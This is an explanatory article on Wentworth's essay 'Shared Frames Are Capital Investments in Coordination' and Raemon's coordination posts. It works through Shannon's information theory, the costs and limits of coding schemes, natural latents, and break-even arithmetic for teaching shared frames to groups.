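# "Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination": John Wentworth's Essay and Raemon's Work on Coordination

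## The two posts and the ideas they start from

*Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* is a 2021 essay by John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). It is about why people who want the same thing still find it hard to work together. Wentworth argues that joint work gets easier once everyone involved has learned the same way of looking at the problem. Learning it takes time up front, but the group only has to do it once and benefits for years, just as a factory buys a machine and then runs it every day.

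Wentworth's earlier essay, *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, gives an example of the problem shared frames are meant to solve. A car dealership's marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones because the two departments sit apart and seldom talk. A customer who phones about an advertised car gets a confused answer. Giving the salespeople the list of advertisements wouldn't quite fix this, because someone would still have to put it into a form they can use. Suppose the whole staff spent an afternoon learning to treat every advertisement as a promise about one car on the lot. The training itself wouldn't sell any cars, but afterwards marketing would know what to pass on and sales would know what to look up, without having to explain themselves to each other every time a customer called.

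Wentworth posted his essay on 23 September 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. On 6 September, Raemon had posted *Coordination Schemes Are Capital Investments*, which makes a parallel argument about procedures such as auctions and votes. Raemon is Raymond Arnold, a member of the team that runs LessWrong and an organiser there since 2011. Raemon was still moderating the forum and posting on it in August 2026.

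LessWrong's *Coordination Cooperation* page defines coordination as the challenge separate actors face in jointly choosing actions that lead to a good outcome. Driving on the same side of the road is an easy case, while moving everyone to a better social network is hard because the first person to move finds nobody there. The page reserves "cooperation" for cases where each party is also tempted to gain at the others' expense. Nobody at the dealership faces that temptation, since everyone there wants to sell the car.

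### The maze

The phrase "capital investment" comes from Wentworth's November 2019 post *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, which has little to do with groups. In LessWrong's vocabulary, a gears-level model is an understanding of a system's internal parts and how they affect each other. Wentworth contrasts it with black-box methods, where someone tries things and keeps whatever works without learning why.

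Wentworth's first example is a maze. Most people solve a maze by following a path while it seems to lead towards the exit and backing up when they hit a dead end. Wentworth suggests looking first for a long chain of connected walls with a single opening. Such a chain cuts the maze in two, so any route from one side to the other has to go through the opening. Finding the chain can easily take as long as finding the way out, so the search is wasted effort for somebody who will cross the maze only once. It becomes worthwhile if they will cross many times between different points, because the chain is the same for every trip and they only have to find it once.

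The same trade-off exists in business. A company that refinances car loans can test hundreds of advertisements and keep the best performer, or it can get credit data and learn how its borrowers behave. Testing is cheaper and brings results immediately, but the winning advertisement becomes less effective when the audience changes. What the company learns about borrowers is more likely to stay true. Wentworth thinks testing is sometimes the better choice, as it is for a startup with six months of money left, though someone with a thousand years to live should want only the lasting knowledge.

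Wentworth's evidence is mostly examples like these. The closest thing to a test is an experiment in which groups moved weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings by trial and error but hardly improved at predicting how untried settings would perform. Wentworth expects that people who had to tune many different wheels would be more likely to work out the physics. Only this prediction bears on investment, and the experiment didn't test it, because the subjects dealt with a single set of conditions. He also writes that gears-level knowledge pays dividends forever, which is true of a maze as long as its walls stay in place.

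### From one person to a group

Raemon's post links to the maze post and applies its reasoning to coordination schemes, which are explicit procedures for reaching a joint decision. A new scheme takes more work than improvising a decision, but once everyone in a group has worked to understand it, they can reuse it, as Raemon found after a few rounds of dividing up rooms by auction. He also applies the idea of gears, saying that a person who understands why one scheme works will learn similar ones faster.

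A person who studies a maze alone does all the work of learning it and gets all the benefit. In a group, other members have to do some of the learning too. If only one member of a committee understands a voting rule, the committee can't use it until the others have learned it.

Raemon wrote in his post that somebody must have been the first to invent money, markets and voting. A reader replied that markets can run without anyone understanding them, that money-like things can arise the same way, and that nobody sat down to invent language, the oldest coordination tool. Raemon agreed, and said that thinking in terms of inventors was a mistake he kept making when writing about coordination. He added that slow cultural accumulation won't improve things fast enough for the present century.

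The concession matters to the investment comparison because investors choose to spend now for a later return. One case in Wentworth's 2019 post fits that description badly. Indigenous South Americans used an elaborate procedure to leach the cyanide out of manioc, though they had no chemistry to explain it. The Portuguese took the plant to Africa without the procedure, and people there fell ill. Nobody had planned to invest in that knowledge. "Capital investment" is therefore a poor account of how money or language came about, but it suits schemes that people deliberately teach one another, which Raemon wanted more of.

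### The Coordination Frontier

Raemon describes the post as the second in *The Coordination Frontier*, a sequence (numbered series) of LessWrong posts. Wentworth's essay links to its introduction but isn't labeled as part of the sequence.

Raemon started the sequence out of annoyance. He had in mind about six people in the rationalist community, the people around LessWrong who try to improve their own reasoning. Many of the six were, by his account, smarter than he was, and several were keen on coordination theory, but they despaired of coordinating with each other. He believed that people who have thought hard about how groups should decide tend to arrive at different principles, and can then spend hours or years arguing about how to decide. He hoped to find principles that would get such people past the impasse, and to advance the art of coordination more generally.

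To explain where the frontier lies he set it among three neighbouring ideas:

- **The baseline** is what most people around you already do. In one town shopkeepers post a price, in another they haggle, and hardly anyone in either place thinks of it as a technique.
- **Pioneers** are people who try something beyond the baseline. They may be inventing a voting system from scratch, or reinventing approval voting (where voters can back as many candidates as they like) without knowing that it exists.
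- **The frontier** is the best that anyone now knows how to do. Raemon's example is nuclear deterrence. Thomas Schelling and other game theorists saw that in some ways both superpowers were better off if each could reliably strike back, at a time when most people probably didn't understand the reasoning.
- **The limit** is the best joint decision that a given set of people could possibly reach, with the time they have to think and talk.

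Raemon's use of "frontier" varies slightly. In one place it means cutting-edge techniques that most people would not find obvious. In another it means a Pareto frontier, the set of strategies from which a group can't do better by one measure without doing worse by another. In a notice for a LessWrong meetup on the subject, the term was a placeholder that also covered morality and game theory. Most of his uses can be read simply as the best coordination techniques now known, most of which are unfamiliar to most people.

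That unfamiliarity is what ties the frontier to investment. Raemon guessed in the introduction that a novel way of coordinating usually costs more than it gains on the spot, and that most of its value lies in the future. He also listed some open problems. One was that groups are slow to agree on which frame to use when they coordinate, partly because the choice is itself a negotiation, often with winners and losers. (Two years later he was unsure how much the sequence mattered.)

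### What a frame is

Wentworth's essay came out that same month and is entirely about frames. He says a frame suggests which questions to ask, which approximations to make, what to focus on or ignore, and how to break a problem into parts. His main example is Claude Shannon's theory of information, but the dealership can illustrate the same points. If every advertisement is a promise about one car, the question to ask when the phone rings is whether that car is still on the lot. The advertised price approximates what the customer expects to pay. Salespeople can ignore which campaign the advertisement belonged to. The work divides between marketing, which keeps a list of promised cars, and sales, which uses the list to answer customers.

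Wentworth's *Framing Practicum*, a set of exercises in spotting where a piece of mathematics applies, describes its "framing tools" in nearly the same words, but leaves out breaking up the problem. The omission makes sense in exercises for a single reader, but in a group, the way people divide a problem determines who does what and where their work has to fit together.

In the economic comparison, a frame by itself is an idea, like the design for a machine, and anyone can copy it without using it up. A shared frame is more like the machines themselves, built and installed. Just as somebody has to build the machines, every member of the group has to learn the frame.

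Two more terms explain what Wentworth thinks the group gets in return. The first is inferential distance, which LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* page defines as the number of steps or concepts one person must supply before another can follow the point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, wrote about it in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007). He imagined a hunter-gatherer who finds a new oasis and needs to tell the tribe only where it is, since everybody already knows what an oasis is and why water is good to drink. Yudkowsky thought people still expect conversations to be like that, and so leave out steps their listeners need. A shared frame supplies many of those steps in advance.

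The other term is common knowledge. Suppose each student in a class has privately heard that the instructor will be late, but may believe that nobody else knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls this mutual knowledge. If one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. According to the Alignment Forum's *Common Knowledge* page, people can act on such information and trust that others are acting on it too, but true common knowledge is rather hard to establish.

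Wentworth counts common knowledge among the things that a shared frame provides, but he skips a step. If the dealership's employees each read about the new rule separately in an email, a salesperson may still doubt that marketing follows it and walk out to the lot to check. Learning the same frame separately gives people only mutual knowledge. For common knowledge, they also have to see one another using the frame.

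### Wentworth's frames and Raemon's

Raemon had by then been writing about frames for two years, using the term more loosely. His *Noticing Frame Differences* (30 September 2019) defines them as "different ways of seeing, thinking and/or communicating". It describes people who talk past each other because one wants to trace causes and the other wants to explore feelings, or one is looking for a trade and the other for a fight. Readers found the definition vague. In a follow-up, which LessWrong's *Frames* page dates to 3 November 2019, Raemon explained that he had been combining three metaphors into one, and illustrated them with a couple arguing about the minimum wage.

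A picture frame is the purpose and setting of a conversation, as when one partner wants to find the best policy and the other wants to avoid a quarrel. A window frame is the part of the world a person is looking at. One partner has friends who struggle with regulations in their small businesses, and the other has friends who can't pay their bills on the minimum wage. A framework is a way of fitting ideas together and deciding what counts as evidence. One partner trusts textbook economics, and the other trusts studies that found no loss of jobs.

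The window frame is close to Wentworth's "what to pay attention to or ignore", and the framework overlaps with his approximations and his ways of dividing a problem. The picture frame has no real counterpart in his definition. From here on, "frame" has Wentworth's narrower sense, for two reasons. The claim about investment applies only to things that take effort to learn and that people can reuse, and neither is true of the purpose of one evening's conversation. The narrower sense also allows a frame to be wrong. People can check whether an approximation is accurate, but it's much harder to say what would make a "way of communicating" incorrect. In a later review of *Shared Frames*, Raemon called much of the forum's talk about frames vague and welcomed Wentworth's engineering approach.

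Wentworth's narrower sense of "frame" leaves some things out, such as disagreements about how to debate. One of Raemon's reasons for writing in 2019 was a long debate about the future of AI between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, after which neither seemed to have changed his mind much. They clashed partly over frames in Wentworth's sense, since Hanson saw the matter through economics and Yudkowsky through the theory of optimisation. But Yudkowsky also wanted to settle each step before moving to the next, while Hanson preferred to let doubtful remarks pass until he could see which ones mattered to the main point.

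A shared frame would help less in another of Raemon's cases. A manager and a subordinate argue over whether to cancel the subordinate's project. Both talk about revenue and morale, but the stakes are mostly their own pay and standing. They could agree completely on how to analyse the project and still have the same argument.

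## How a shared frame makes joint work easier, and what makes a frame correct

In *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination*, Wentworth imagines engineers designing a long-distance telephone line before Shannon published his theory of information. One team designs the cable, and another designs the encoder, which turns speech into a signal for the cable to carry. Both teams have to worry about crosstalk, where a caller hears parts of someone else's conversation.

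The cable team wants to build a cable with as much bandwidth as possible and let the encoder team work out how to use it. The encoder team wants a cable that carries as many crosstalk-free calls as possible, and the best cable for that depends on the encoding. Each team asks questions that the other considers irrelevant. Wentworth thinks their underlying disagreement is about a factual question, whether a clever encoder can get close to the greatest possible number of calls out of any cable. If it can, the cable team can ignore crosstalk. But the teams may argue for a long time before they identify this question.

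Before Shannon's information theory, engineers tied the content of a call to the way they sent it, so that the voltage on the wire rose and fell with the sound of the voice. Shannon showed that they could measure the message and the channel separately, both in bits, and design each without knowing the details of the other.

Suppose a channel carries one binary digit at a time and flips 11% of them at random, so that a 0 arrives as a 1 or a 1 as a 0. If *p* is the share of digits flipped, the channel's capacity in bits per use is

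C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For *p* = 0.11, H is almost exactly 0.5, which leaves a capacity of about 0.5 bits. The channel loses half its capacity even though 89% of its digits are right, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong, and finding out would take about half a bit of information per digit.

An encoder that produces 1,000 bits a second therefore needs about 2,000 uses of the channel a second, whether the bits come from speech, text or pictures. Shannon proved that engineers who code long blocks of digits together can make errors as rare as they like with only slightly more than 2,000 uses a second. This was far from obvious. Sending each digit three times and having the receiver take a majority vote, a simple way to guard against errors, needs 3,000 uses a second and still gets about 3.4% of the digits wrong.

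This result lets the two teams divide the work. The encoder team tries to represent speech in as few bits as possible, and the cable team tries to carry as many bits as possible. If the cable team cuts the share of flipped digits from 11% to 5%, capacity rises to about 0.71 bits per use, and the same 1,000 bits need only about 1,400 uses. The cable team can do this without knowing anything about human speech. The teams only have to tell each other a number of bits per second and the delay on the line.

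Wentworth points out that information theory didn't come with a method for getting more calls through Bell's wires, since practical compression came later. He thinks its immediate value was this way of dividing the problem. That is plausible, but the two teams are imaginary, and he gives no evidence of how Bell Labs engineers organised their work before and after Shannon.

### Where the separation breaks down

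Wentworth writes that Shannon's proofs guarantee the frame's accuracy. The guarantee holds for one sender, one receiver and very long messages. Kostina and Verdú (2012), in *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime*, found that when messages are short, engineers can do considerably better by designing compression and error correction together.

The reason is that either half can do worse than usual on a short batch. Imagine a sensor that sends yes-or-no readings over the channel above, and suppose 11% of the readings are "yes". By the same formula, each reading contains about half a bit, so in the long run one use of the channel per reading is enough. But a short batch may contain more yeses than usual and compress badly, or the channel may flip more digits than usual. If separate teams design the two halves, each team has to leave a safety margin for its own half.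 A joint design needs a smaller total margin, because the readings and the channel are seldom both much worse than usual at once.

Kostina and Verdú's approximate formulas give the following figures for this sensor, if one batch in a hundred may fail:

| Readings in a batch | Channel uses, joint design | Channel uses, separate design |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,210 | about 1,330 |
| 100,000 | about 102,000 | about 103,100 |

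The penalty for separate design is about 10% for the small batch and about 1% for the large one. Engineers can reduce it by coding longer batches, but at 2,000 uses a second the large batch takes more than 50 seconds to send, which is too long for a telephone call. Wentworth tells engineers to watch the delay as well as the number of bits, but he doesn't mention that a shorter delay makes the separation itself less accurate.

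Sometimes nobody needs to design a code. *Linear Programming based Converses for Finite Blocklength Lossy Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2016) uses the same 11% channel to compare limits on coding, with random bits and a receiver who accepts 11% of them being wrong. For that receiver, sending the bits unchanged does as well on average as the best possible code. Kostina and Verdú found that even when source and channel don't match so neatly, sending symbols one at a time is sometimes the best known strategy for short messages.

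When several people send over one channel, separation can fail even for long messages. Suppose two senders each transmit a 0 or a 1 at the same moment, and the receiver gets only the sum. The pair of digits is equally likely to be 00, 01 or 11, and is never 10. If both senders transmit their digits uncoded, the receiver can work out both digits from the sum. Yet each pair contains about 1.58 bits, and senders who first compress their digits and then code them for the channel can get at most 1.5 bits through per use. Compression removes the relation between the digits that made the uncoded method work.

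This matters for Wentworth's example because crosstalk is interference between conversations. A telephone company can avoid the difficulty by running all the calls on a cable through one encoder, which in effect makes them one sender, but callers who encode their signals separately can't. Even so, a 10% penalty would probably do less harm than having two teams who can't agree on what they are building.

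### Correct frames and useful frames

Wentworth divides a frame into two layers. The first consists of its approximations and what it leads people to notice or ignore. A frame is correct if its approximations are accurate and the things it leads people to ignore really are small. The second layer consists of the questions the frame suggests and the ways it divides a problem, which make it useful, especially to a group.

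A frame's usefulness for joint work depends on whether the frame is correct. An engineer who asks how many bits per second a cable can carry assumes that bits per second is the right measure of a cable. Two teams that split the work assume that nothing important passes between the halves except what they have agreed to tell each other. At the car dealership, the rule that an advertisement is a promise about one car is correct if callers mostly want that car. If most of them are calling about loans, marketing's list of promised cars won't help the salespeople much, even if it divides the work neatly.

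A frame can also be correct but useless. For example, the colour of a cable's casing doesn't affect the calls inside it, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide who should do what. So Wentworth advises people designing a frame to look first for something that can be safely ignored, prove by mathematics or experiment that it can be, and then find questions, or a way to divide the problem, that take advantage of this.

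Wentworth illustrates this with early scientists who want to predict how fast a sled will go down a hill. They get the same speed every time if they control the sled's weight, the material of its underside, the material of the hill and the angle of the slope. Everything else in the world affects the speed only through those four variables, at least approximately. Wentworth calls such a set of variables a mediator. Knowing the mediator helps the scientists decide what to ask about any new sled.

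Wentworth considers the search for mediators the core problem of science. A frame is more useful when its variables are fewer and simpler and account for a wider range of results. Theorems serve the same purpose in mathematics. If three conditions guarantee a result, a person who wants that result can check those three and ignore everything else.

He also describes how such frames go wrong. An experiment may have a hidden control, a condition the experimenters never varied. His example is gravity, which hardly changes within a laboratory. The temperature of the snow might be another if the scientists ran all their trials in January. Repeating the result shows only that the four variables are enough while everything else stays roughly as it was during the trials. People can forget a theorem's conditions in the same way, such as the length of the message in Shannon's theorem.

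People may also start aiming for whatever the frame measures well. Wentworth imagines a mining company that wants to bring ore down a mountain by sled. Its engineers have a convenient way to analyze speed, so they concentrate on weight, materials and slope, and forget to ask whether the sled will hold together. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people target it. Telephone engineers who cared only about bits per second could similarly code longer and longer blocks until callers had to wait for each other's replies.

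Everything the engineers believed about the sled's speed was true. But by Wentworth's definition, their frame was correct for predicting speed and incorrect for moving ore, because the sled's strength matters a great deal when moving ore. So people need to say what they want a frame for before they can judge whether it is correct.

### When everyone shares a wrong frame

Wentworth argues that it matters which frame people agree on, whereas for some coordination problems, such as which side of the road to drive on, any agreement will do. If the engineers all agree to ignore crosstalk and no encoder can deal with it, they will have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a useless cable. Engineers who are still arguing at least know they haven't agreed on a design, and can hold off building one.

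Suppose the cable costs $300 million, and another year of argument would cost $30 million but would settle whether the agreed frame is correct. Building now is then the worse choice if there is more than a one in ten chance that the frame is wrong. For a cheap prototype, building now could easily be the better choice.

Disagreement protects the engineers from wasting money only if they know they disagree. In Wentworth's example, the encoder team may assume that the cable will minimise crosstalk while the cable team pursues bandwidth alone, so their parts don't work together. They waste the money even though neither team has accepted the other's frame.

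A commenter on the essay thought a wrong frame could still be useful if it wasn't too wrong. The world is too complicated to think about all at once, they said, and even a rough way of dividing it up makes thinking easier and gives colleagues a way to talk. They suggested that the danger might be that people forget they adopted the frame for convenience, without strong evidence for it. Wentworth agreed that a less wrong frame can be less "costly" than a more wrong one, which matters especially while nobody knows the right one. He explained that by "costly" he meant worse than using the right frame.

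That comparison differs from the one in the cable example, where the alternative was open disagreement. A rough frame may well be better than none for deciding what to try next, when people can still change their minds, but it is a poor basis for laying a cable across an ocean. The commenter's condition also matters, because engineers who remember that ignoring crosstalk was only a working assumption are more likely to test it before they build.

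Someone still has to point out when the assumption looks doubtful, and that is harder once everyone shares it. Douglas and owencb (2026), in *In-frame vs out-of-frame critique*, distinguish criticism that accepts a group's goals and assumptions from criticism that doesn't. Telling the cable team how to carry more bits is in-frame criticism, while telling it that bits are the wrong thing to count is out-of-frame. Douglas and owencb think groups find in-frame criticism easier to absorb. In their view, groups needn't always be open to out-of-frame criticism, which can slow them down and is often in bad faith, but should sometimes listen to it because frames nearly always have blind spots.

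### Whether frames are anything more than truths

Said Achmiz, a LessWrong commenter, wasn't convinced that the concept of a frame was needed. He asked whether Wentworth was simply describing people discovering important truths and then working out their consequences. Wentworth had given no example of two competing frames that were both correct, or of anyone creating a useful frame on purpose, even though part of the essay is about how to create them. Achmiz thought the essay only showed that one could think in terms of frames, without giving a good reason to do so.

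Raemon quoted this objection in his January 2023 review of the essay and rather liked it. He mainly wanted more examples, since the essay relies so heavily on Shannon. He thought they would make the essay more persuasive to sceptics and more useful to people who want to design frames. He added that his own earlier posts had plenty of examples, but he hadn't chosen them with engineering in mind.

Achmiz is right about much of this. Whether an approximation is accurate is a question of truth, and Shannon's theorem would be true even if nobody called it a frame. But his demand for two correct frames that compete is easy to meet. A physicist can predict a sled's speed at the bottom of a hill by adding up the forces on it along the way, or by working out how much energy it gains from the drop and loses to friction. The two methods require different measurements and divide up the calculation differently,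 so two people who want to share the work have to choose one. They can't choose by correctness, because both methods are correct. Achmiz's complaint that nobody has shown a useful frame being made on purpose is harder to answer from Wentworth's essay.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave a different defense of the word "frame". In *Meta-rationality and frames*, Ngo (2023) defined a frame very roughly as a cluster of things in the mind, such as beliefs, habits, skills and values, that tend to be active together. This is far broader than Wentworth's definition. Ngo's examples include environmentalism, Darwinism, stoicism and ambition. He chose the word partly because of the "frame problem" in AI and philosophy, the problem of telling what an action will and won't affect. That problem is close to Wentworth's interest in what people can ignore.

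In *Frames in context* (2023), Ngo argued that frames aren't simply true or false. Darwin's original theory had gaps and mistakes but was still much better than its rivals. Newton's mechanics is less true than Einstein's but, unlike Aristotle's, is close enough for most purposes. Ngo also doubted that people can always rank frames on a single scale of truth. He imagined an economist and an environmentalist arguing about climate change. The economist predicts the effects of particular policies more accurately. The environmentalist makes a few large predictions, such as that these policies won't keep carbon dioxide below a certain level, and thinks most of the economist's figures hardly matter.

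One reader replied that much of what Ngo called partial truth was uncertainty about where a model applies. The belief that the Earth is flat gives accurate predictions over a small enough area, and the belief that it is a sphere does so over a much larger one. Ngo wasn't persuaded, because he thought a description could also fit a single thing more or less well.

Ngo and Wentworth differ less over truth than they may seem to. Wentworth defines correctness with words like "accurate" and "small", which allow for degrees, and he told his commenter that some frames are less wrong than others. They differ more over values, because Ngo's frames include views about what people ought to do. He thinks that changing the factual part of a frame often changes the moral part too, as when someone stops believing in God and then gives up their religion's moral rules. Such a frame can't be just a set of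 truths, and it would be much harder to check than Shannon's. Ngo has since largely stopped using the word "frame". When he published a further part of the series that he had written in 2023, he explained that he now tries to be much more precise.

### Whether people know that they share a frame

Wentworth says that a shared frame gives people common knowledge of what to ask and what to ignore, but those who learn it separately, as at the dealership, have only mutual knowledge. In the cable example, the cable team can leave crosstalk alone only if it trusts the encoder team to deal with it. If the cable engineers know the theory but aren't sure that the encoder engineers accept it, they may add shielding just in case and lose some of the savings from dividing the work.

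A meeting where both teams agreed to a written specification would do much to solve this. The engineers probably don't need common knowledge in the strict sense. It may be enough for the cable team to see the encoder team start work on crosstalk.

Common knowledge of what to ignore is harder to get, because people often ignore things they have never thought about, and a specification can only list assumptions that somebody has noticed. The scientists with the sled all ignored gravity, but if it never occurred to any of them that gravity might vary, they couldn't know that they were ignoring it, let alone that the others were too.

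People may also use the same word for a frame but mean different things by it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study a mathematical version of this problem, in which two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, make exactly the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with hidden variables, called latents, and Bob's may be quite unlike Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain of working out her latent from Bob's, whatever latent Bob has chosen.

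Alice's latent, Λ, has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. This is the property that the sled's four variables had. Another example is the bias of a loaded die, which accounts for any connection between one roll and the next.
- **Redundancy:** Alice can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is like this, if any small patch of the bicycle is enough to show it.

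A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The die's bias isn't a natural latent for single rolls, because nobody can work it out from one roll. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated portions of the gas. Both portions have the same temperature, and once Alice knows it, the detailed state of one tells her nothing more about the other.

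Bob's latent must also be a mediator, so any information that X₁ and X₂ share has to pass through it. Alice's natural latent consists entirely of this shared information, so she can recover it from Bob's. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so Alice can be sure of recovering hers from his only if she can work it out from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately met.

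Without redundancy, someone with a correct frame can't be sure of recovering it from a colleague's. In the sled example, suppose Alice tracks Wentworth's four variables, while Bob replaces the two materials with a single number for the friction between them. Bob can predict the speed just as well, but Alice can't tell from his number whether the sled was wood on ice or steel on snow.

Natural latents don't always exist, and in practice the interesting ones are usually approximate. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to split what they observe into parts. The cable and encoder teams didn't meet this assumption at first, because they disagreed about what a clever encoder could do. Once they had settled that, they might be able to use the theorem to work out whether they could translate each other's concepts, but not to decide which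 team should deal with crosstalk.

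## What a shared frame costs and when it repays the cost

The first time Raemon used a second-price auction, he found it slow and rather annoying. He and some others were moving into an apartment and had to decide who got which room. In earlier apartments, he and his flatmates had looked at the sizes of the rooms and picked round prices that sounded fair. This time, everyone secretly wrote down the most they would pay for each room, and the highest bidder got it at the price of the second-highest bid.

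In *Coordination Schemes Are Capital Investments*, Raemon recounts that somebody had to explain the rule for auctioning rooms to him patiently, and he may not have trusted it until the auction was over. He also had to put a value on each room, which was hard because until then he had only needed to decide whether to pay a given price. He isn't certain that the fairer result was worth the effort that day. But later auctions went easily because he knew the rule and had some practice at judging what things were worth to him.

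Another scheme failed because Raemon hadn't understood it. A buyer for his used exercise equipment suggested that they each write down what it was worth to them and then reveal the numbers together. If the buyer's number was higher, they would trade at the midpoint, and otherwise there would be no deal. Raemon assumed they could still haggle afterwards, so he didn't think hard about his number and wrote one that was too high. The buyer refused to haggle because the scheme was meant to avoid it, and Raemon had to sell the equipment on Craigslist.

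Even a rule that takes one minute to state can take much longer to understand. He realised soon afterwards that the scheme works only if both sides commit not to bargain further. He also writes that he was wrong to suspect he should bid strategically, but the suspicion was reasonable. If he would have accepted $40 and the buyer wrote $100, he would have earned $70 by writing an honest number and $90 by writing $80. The commitment makes exaggerating risky but doesn't remove the temptation.

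Sometimes a scheme takes almost no effort to set up. Raemon once moved into a house with people who had all used second-price auctions before. It was obvious who would take which room, but they argued for an hour about how to split the rent. He then suggested that they each write on a napkin what every room should cost. Each person priced their own room higher than the others did. If each list added up to the full rent, the average prices did too, so everyone could pay the average for their room, which was less than they had thought fair. Raemon thinks this depended on trust, and perhaps on what they had learned from auctions.

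Raemon advises teaching a scheme if the group will use it or similar ones several times, or if a lot is at stake. A few hours of explanation may be worth it when people are dividing thousands of dollars, but perhaps not for a hundred. Sometimes the teacher benefits most, because they want to try out a scheme on people who may never need it again. Raemon suggests treating this as a trade and offering those people something for their time. He also warns enthusiasts that what is easy for them may not be easy for everyone, since a group can often use only what its least sophisticated member can handle.

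### Counting the hours

A simple formula can combine these considerations. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, and it applies to frames as well as schemes. Suppose *n* people each spend *c* hours learning a frame, somebody spends *d* hours writing the explanation, and each person then saves *s* hours on every project. The group has its time back after

(nc + d) / (ns) projects.

Suppose ten people each need six hours to learn the frame, and the explanation takes 40 hours to write. If the frame saves each person an hour per project, the group breaks even after ten projects. Now suppose the writer spends another 20 hours on distillation, which means rewriting the explanation so that it is easier to learn. If this cuts the learning time to two hours per person, the group breaks even after eight projects. For a group of 100, the same extra work cuts the break-even point from seven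 projects to three, because it saves 400 hours of learning instead of 40.

People also leave, and their replacements have to learn the frame. If a share *t* of the group is replaced with every project, the newcomers spend a total of *ntc* hours learning it each time. The frame may also be wrong. If there is a one in five chance that it adds an hour to each person's work per project instead of saving one, the average saving falls from 60 minutes to 36. The table shows how many projects it takes, on average, to break even in each case.

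| | 10 people, 6 hours to learn | 10 people, 2 hours to learn | 100 people, 6 hours to learn | 100 people, 2 hours to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody leaves, frame is correct | 10 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| One member in ten leaves per project | 25 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| One in five chance that the frame is wrong | 17 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Both | never | 20 | never | 7 |

Distillation makes a modest difference to a small, stable group with a reliable frame. When there is turnover and doubt about the frame, it can determine whether the investment is worthwhile at all. The table overstates the harm of a wrong frame by ignoring that people can drop it once they notice the problem. But it also assumes that a wrong frame wastes only an hour per project, which is a small loss compared with a useless cable.

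The formula also assumes that somebody decides whether to teach the frame, so it doesn't cover schemes that Raemon conceded had evolved without an inventor.

### Why the first users gain least

The formula treats the group as one investor, but each member decides separately whether to learn the frame. In *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination*, Wentworth describes shared frames as network goods, which, like telephones, become more valuable to each user as more people use them. If only one engineer on a team uses information theory, the result is a confusing argument with the others, whereas the last engineer to learn it can use it with everyone.

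Suppose the hour each person in the group of ten saves per project is divided equally among their dealings with nine colleagues, at just under seven minutes each. The first person to learn the frame saves nothing until someone else learns it. The second saves just under seven minutes per project and, if nobody else joins, needs 54 projects to recover the six hours spent learning it. The tenth saves the full hour and needs only six projects. Nobody has much reason to go first, even though everyone might be better off if they all learned the frame.

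Wentworth therefore advises starting with a small group that can benefit from the frame on its own. Three engineers who work almost entirely with each other might each save close to the full hour once all three know the frame, even if the other seven never learn it. Others then have a reason to learn it too. It also helps if the frame is useful to one person working alone, as information theory is to an engineer.

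He also advises distilling frames into short, intuitive and enjoyable explanations. He points out that his own essay skips the proofs when it explains what Shannon's theory lets engineers separate. But readers who skip the proofs may also miss their conditions, such as the need for long messages, so distillation can make a correct frame easier to misuse as well as easier to learn.

Wentworth says that getting people to adopt a frame is largely a matter of selling it. He thinks good salesmanship can spread a frame that isn't useful, and that correctness usually isn't what persuades people. If so, a frame's popularity is weak evidence that it was a good investment.

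### Jargon and large groups

Jargon is the most visible sign that a group has made this kind of investment. A telephone engineer who has learned information theory understands "capacity" as a precise quantity and associates it with a whole way of dividing up the work. Someone who hasn't learned the theory hears an ordinary word and may not realise they have missed anything.

In *You Get About Five Words* (2019), Raemon guesses how much detail groups of different sizes can coordinate on. Two colleagues who talk for three hours every working day exchange more than four million words in a year. Ten people might all read the same 200,000 words, and a hundred might have several blog posts in common. A thousand can have one post in common, or a post's worth of jargon. Beyond that, he thinks, "you have about five words." He says he made up the numbers and means them only as orders of magnitude.

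He was thinking of the slogan that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, was "talent constrained". People in the movement meant that it lacked people with certain rare skills. Many readers took the slogan to mean that any reasonably talented person could get a job in the movement, and were frustrated when they couldn't.

If Raemon's guess is right and a thousand people won't read more than one post, a frame that takes six hours to learn will never reach most of them, however much time it would save. This is a problem for the right-hand side of the table, where large groups seem to get the best return because the effort of writing one explanation benefits more people. Walmart coordinates more than two million employees, so the limit isn't absolute, but it has managers, training and procedures, and it pays employees to learn them, which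 the writer of a blog post can't do.

One reader of the post thought the central problem was how to build ideas that contain much more than five words but can be represented by five when necessary. Jargon does this for people who have already learned the idea, but the five words have to make sense by themselves to everyone else.

### Codes in organisations

Economists had compared shared language to capital long before either LessWrong post. Kenneth Arrow, in *The Limits of Organization* (1974), called an organisation's specialised language a code and described learning it as an irreversible investment. An employee who leaves can't sell the code or get back the time spent on it.

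Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, modeled Arrow's idea mathematically. A salesperson describes a customer's problem to an engineer, who has to work out exactly what is wrong. Because people can learn only a limited number of words, some words have to cover several problems, and the engineer takes longer to make a diagnosis when the word is broad. The best vocabulary has narrow words for common problems and broad words for rare ones.

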